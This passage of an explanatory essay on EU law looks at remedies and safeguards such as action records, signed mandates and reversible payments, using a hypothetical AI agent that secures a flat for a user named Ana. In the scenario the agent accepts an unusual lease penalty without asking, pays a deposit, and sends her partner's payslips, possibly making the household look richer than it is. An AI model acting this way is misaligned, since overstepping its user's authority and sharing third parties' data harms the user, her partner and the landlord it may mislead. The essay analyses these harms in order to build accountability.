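Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the partner could claim for distress as well as for lost money. In 2023, in another case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove some actual harm, but that it need not be serious. Awards can be small. In January 2025, under the parallel rules for EU institutions, the EU's General Court awarded 400 euros to a man whose IP address the Commission had unlawfully transferred to the United States. Few people would sue for that amount on their own, but a consumer organisation could sue for many people together.

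The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a proven fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Ana loses less from the withdrawal than the directive's title suggests. Her agent is apparently not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have covered it, and she would still have had to prove that the provider was at fault. National law would also still have decided which losses count, and many European countries rarely compensate purely financial loss between people who have no contract.

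### What public documents show about agents

How easily people can use these rights also depends on how developers build agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents from 2020 onwards, covering tasks such as programming, office work and airline bookings. Forty-six are research papers, and the other 17 include technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that does more than answer with text, in enough detail to assess at least two of the functions the paper studies.

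One person did the main coding, recording whether each function was clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent. Running the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. A feedback form counted as clear evidence of contestability only if the document explained how someone would review the complaint.

| Function | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear | Absent |
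|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential acts | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or reversal | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Each of the middle three functions was inapplicable to one further document. The only clear case of contestability came from a general framework for designing contestable AI, not from a description of an agent.

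Thirty documents clearly showed effects on third parties. According to Shi and DiFranzo, these effects seldom came with notice, standing (the right to bring a challenge), an identifier for the act or a route to challenge it. They give no count, so this finding is less certain than the figures in the table. In one of their examples, an airline agent changes a booking for several travellers. All of them need a way to have a mistake corrected, even if only one spoke to the agent.

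Shi and DiFranzo stress that they studied what documents disclose, not what companies do. For example, a paper on tests of booking agents might not mention an airline's complaints department. They deliberately chose technically detailed sources in English, and research papers dominate the sample. No second coder independently checked the results, which matters most for the large "partly present" category. As a further check, they searched the texts for relevant terms. Terms for tools and records had an average hit rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms such as rollback and appeal. This difference supports the general pattern but does not show whether any safeguard works.

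The study is therefore reasonable evidence that developers describe what agents do far more fully than how to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo also argue that detailed records can create a false sense of accountability. If users stop watching an agent and receive only a log afterwards, they have to find and prove its errors themselves, often too late to prevent the harm.

### Identifiers, signed mandates and reversible payments

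An identifier for each act would help people at the first two steps. Ana's application could include a line with the agent provider's name and a reference number. The number need not reveal anything about Ana to strangers, because only the provider would need to be able to link it to her. The partner could quote it in a complaint without access to her account. But the landlord receives the application, so someone would still have to notify the partner.

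The number would lead to an action record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that such a record link the original request, the permission, the relevant rule, the data involved, the time and any checks. In Ana's case, it would show the instruction to "find and secure a flat" and the lease text the agent read, but no question about the penalty. A court could use the record to decide what the agent had authority to do.

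A signed mandate is a set of instructions to the agent that the user has digitally signed and the counterparty's software can verify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases. Users can approve a particular basket of goods or set conditions for a later purchase by the agent. If Ana's mandate for a flat excluded any exit penalty above one month's rent, a landlord who received it could hardly claim he believed the agent had authority to accept a higher one. But if she had signed a mandate to accept "any terms", it would be strong evidence against her.

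Other proposals aim to make agents' actions reversible. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere described GoEX, a system that lets users undo an agent's actions where possible and limits the possible damage where it is not. Ana's deposit could be held in an independent account for two days before going to the landlord. He would be less certain of receiving it and might prefer a tenant who paid at once, so this would work best if a portal required it of everyone.

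### The objection to logging everything

A complete log of an agent that reads mail would contain some of a person's most private information, as well as letters from people who never agreed to the agent's involvement. Employees, hackers or the police might gain access to it. The provider might end up keeping a second copy of the payslips to help the partner complain about a disclosure. Shi and DiFranzo take this objection seriously and reject maximum logging. They cite Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can itself increase surveillance. Only nine of the 63 documents clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

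One option is to record only consequential acts, such as sending a document, making a payment or accepting a contract. This makes the log much smaller, but the partner could not then find out whether the agent had read other letters without sending them. The provider can also store a digital fingerprint of a document, a short code computed from its contents, instead of a copy. If the landlord later produced the payslips, the code would prove that they were the ones the agent sent.

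Access can also differ by role. In Shi and DiFranzo's proposal, affected people would see only the act that concerned them, the claimed authority for it, the responsible provider and the available remedy. Developers could see technical errors, and auditors could see permissions and rules. All these views would refer to the same act, which would make it harder for the provider to give people conflicting accounts.

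The hardest question is how long to keep the records. Deleting them after a month would protect privacy, but Ana might not discover the penalty until she wants to move out. Shi and DiFranzo would set different periods for different kinds of act and preserve the relevant records once a dispute begins. A record of an accepted lease should probably be kept for as long as people can bring claims under the lease, while a list of viewed advertisements could be deleted within days.

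These measures answer most of the objection, but the provider would still hold any evidence against it. Ana could keep the full record on her own device and give the provider only a fingerprint of it, so neither could change the record unnoticed. The partner would then depend on Ana to produce the record, which could be awkward if the complaint is partly about her.

### Ana tries to recover the deposit

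Suppose Ana reads the lease the next morning, decides not to move in and wants her 1,200 euros back. She can see the payment in her account, and the lease names the landlord. She asks the provider for the record of what the agent did with her data. Under the GDPR, the provider normally has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. She could let the agent write the request, but she would then be using the provider's product to complain about the provider.

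Asking her bank is Ana's quickest way to seek a refund, but it probably won't work. EU payment law requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Ana gave the agent access to the account so that it could secure a flat, and the deposit was below the cap, so the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised.

If a court finds that the agent had no authority to accept the lease, or that Ana can cancel it for another reason, the landlord must return the deposit. If the lease is valid, he can keep the deposit as security until the tenancy ends and deduct what she owes him. Even if a court strikes out the exit penalty as unfair, she still owes rent until the lease ends. In Germany, tenants with an open-ended lease must give about three months' notice, and the rent for that period could easily exceed the deposit, which could leave her with nothing to recover.

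Ana could then claim her loss from the provider. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, and she could argue that an agent for finding flats should ask before it accepts an unusual penalty. The provider would reply that she told the agent to secure a flat and set no limit except the cap. The directive lets her have the service corrected, get a price reduction or, if the fault is serious enough, end the contract, but it leaves damages to national law.

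Ana's case would depend largely on the record, and it is strong if the record shows that the agent identified the penalty as unusual and accepted it anyway. If the provider is based in another EU country, she can normally sue it in her own country and use the European Small Claims Procedure, which is mostly in writing and covers claims of up to 5,000 euros. She can at least take all five steps, because she has contracts with the bank and the provider, and an actual or supposed one with the landlord.

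### The rival who lost the flat

Another applicant answered the advertisement four hours after Ana's agent had accepted the lease, and the landlord's system sent him a message that the flat was no longer available. He does not know that he lost the flat to an AI agent, and nobody has to tell him, because he never interacted with the agent. It did not process his data, so neither Ana nor her provider has anything to disclose to him.

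He can ask the landlord, who did process his application. If software automatically chose the first complete application and rejected the rest, he might be entitled to an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. An honest explanation would be that he would have got the flat if he had applied four hours earlier. This is clear but gives him nothing to contest, since a landlord may choose the first suitable applicant. If he obtained human intervention, the employee reviewing the decision would find that the flat already had a tenant. He could complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but he would need to point to an infringement, and the Act does not prohibit accepting a lease quickly.

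The rival has a better claim if the landlord's software rejected him because of his ethnic origin. Once he presents facts that suggest discrimination, the landlord must prove that there was none. Such facts are hard to obtain. In Meister (2012), the Court of Justice held that rejected job applicants have no right to know whether the employer hired someone else or why. But it also held that an employer's refusal to give any information can count as one sign of discrimination. The court was interpreting the Racial Equality Directive, among others, and that directive also covers housing, so the same reasoning should apply to landlords. Even if the rival wins, he will probably receive money rather than the flat.

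Perhaps Ana's agent won the flat because it sent the partner's payslips and made the household look richer than it was. The rival might feel cheated, but the false impression misled the landlord, not him. Most national laws would give the rival no compensation, because he had no right to the flat and no contract with Ana.

The rival cannot tell whether he lost because of speed, false information or a discriminatory score, and probably only the last would give him a claim. The landlord's software could include the reason and a reference number in the rejection message at almost no cost. If the stated reason was that someone had applied first, he could drop the matter or ask the landlord to prove it.
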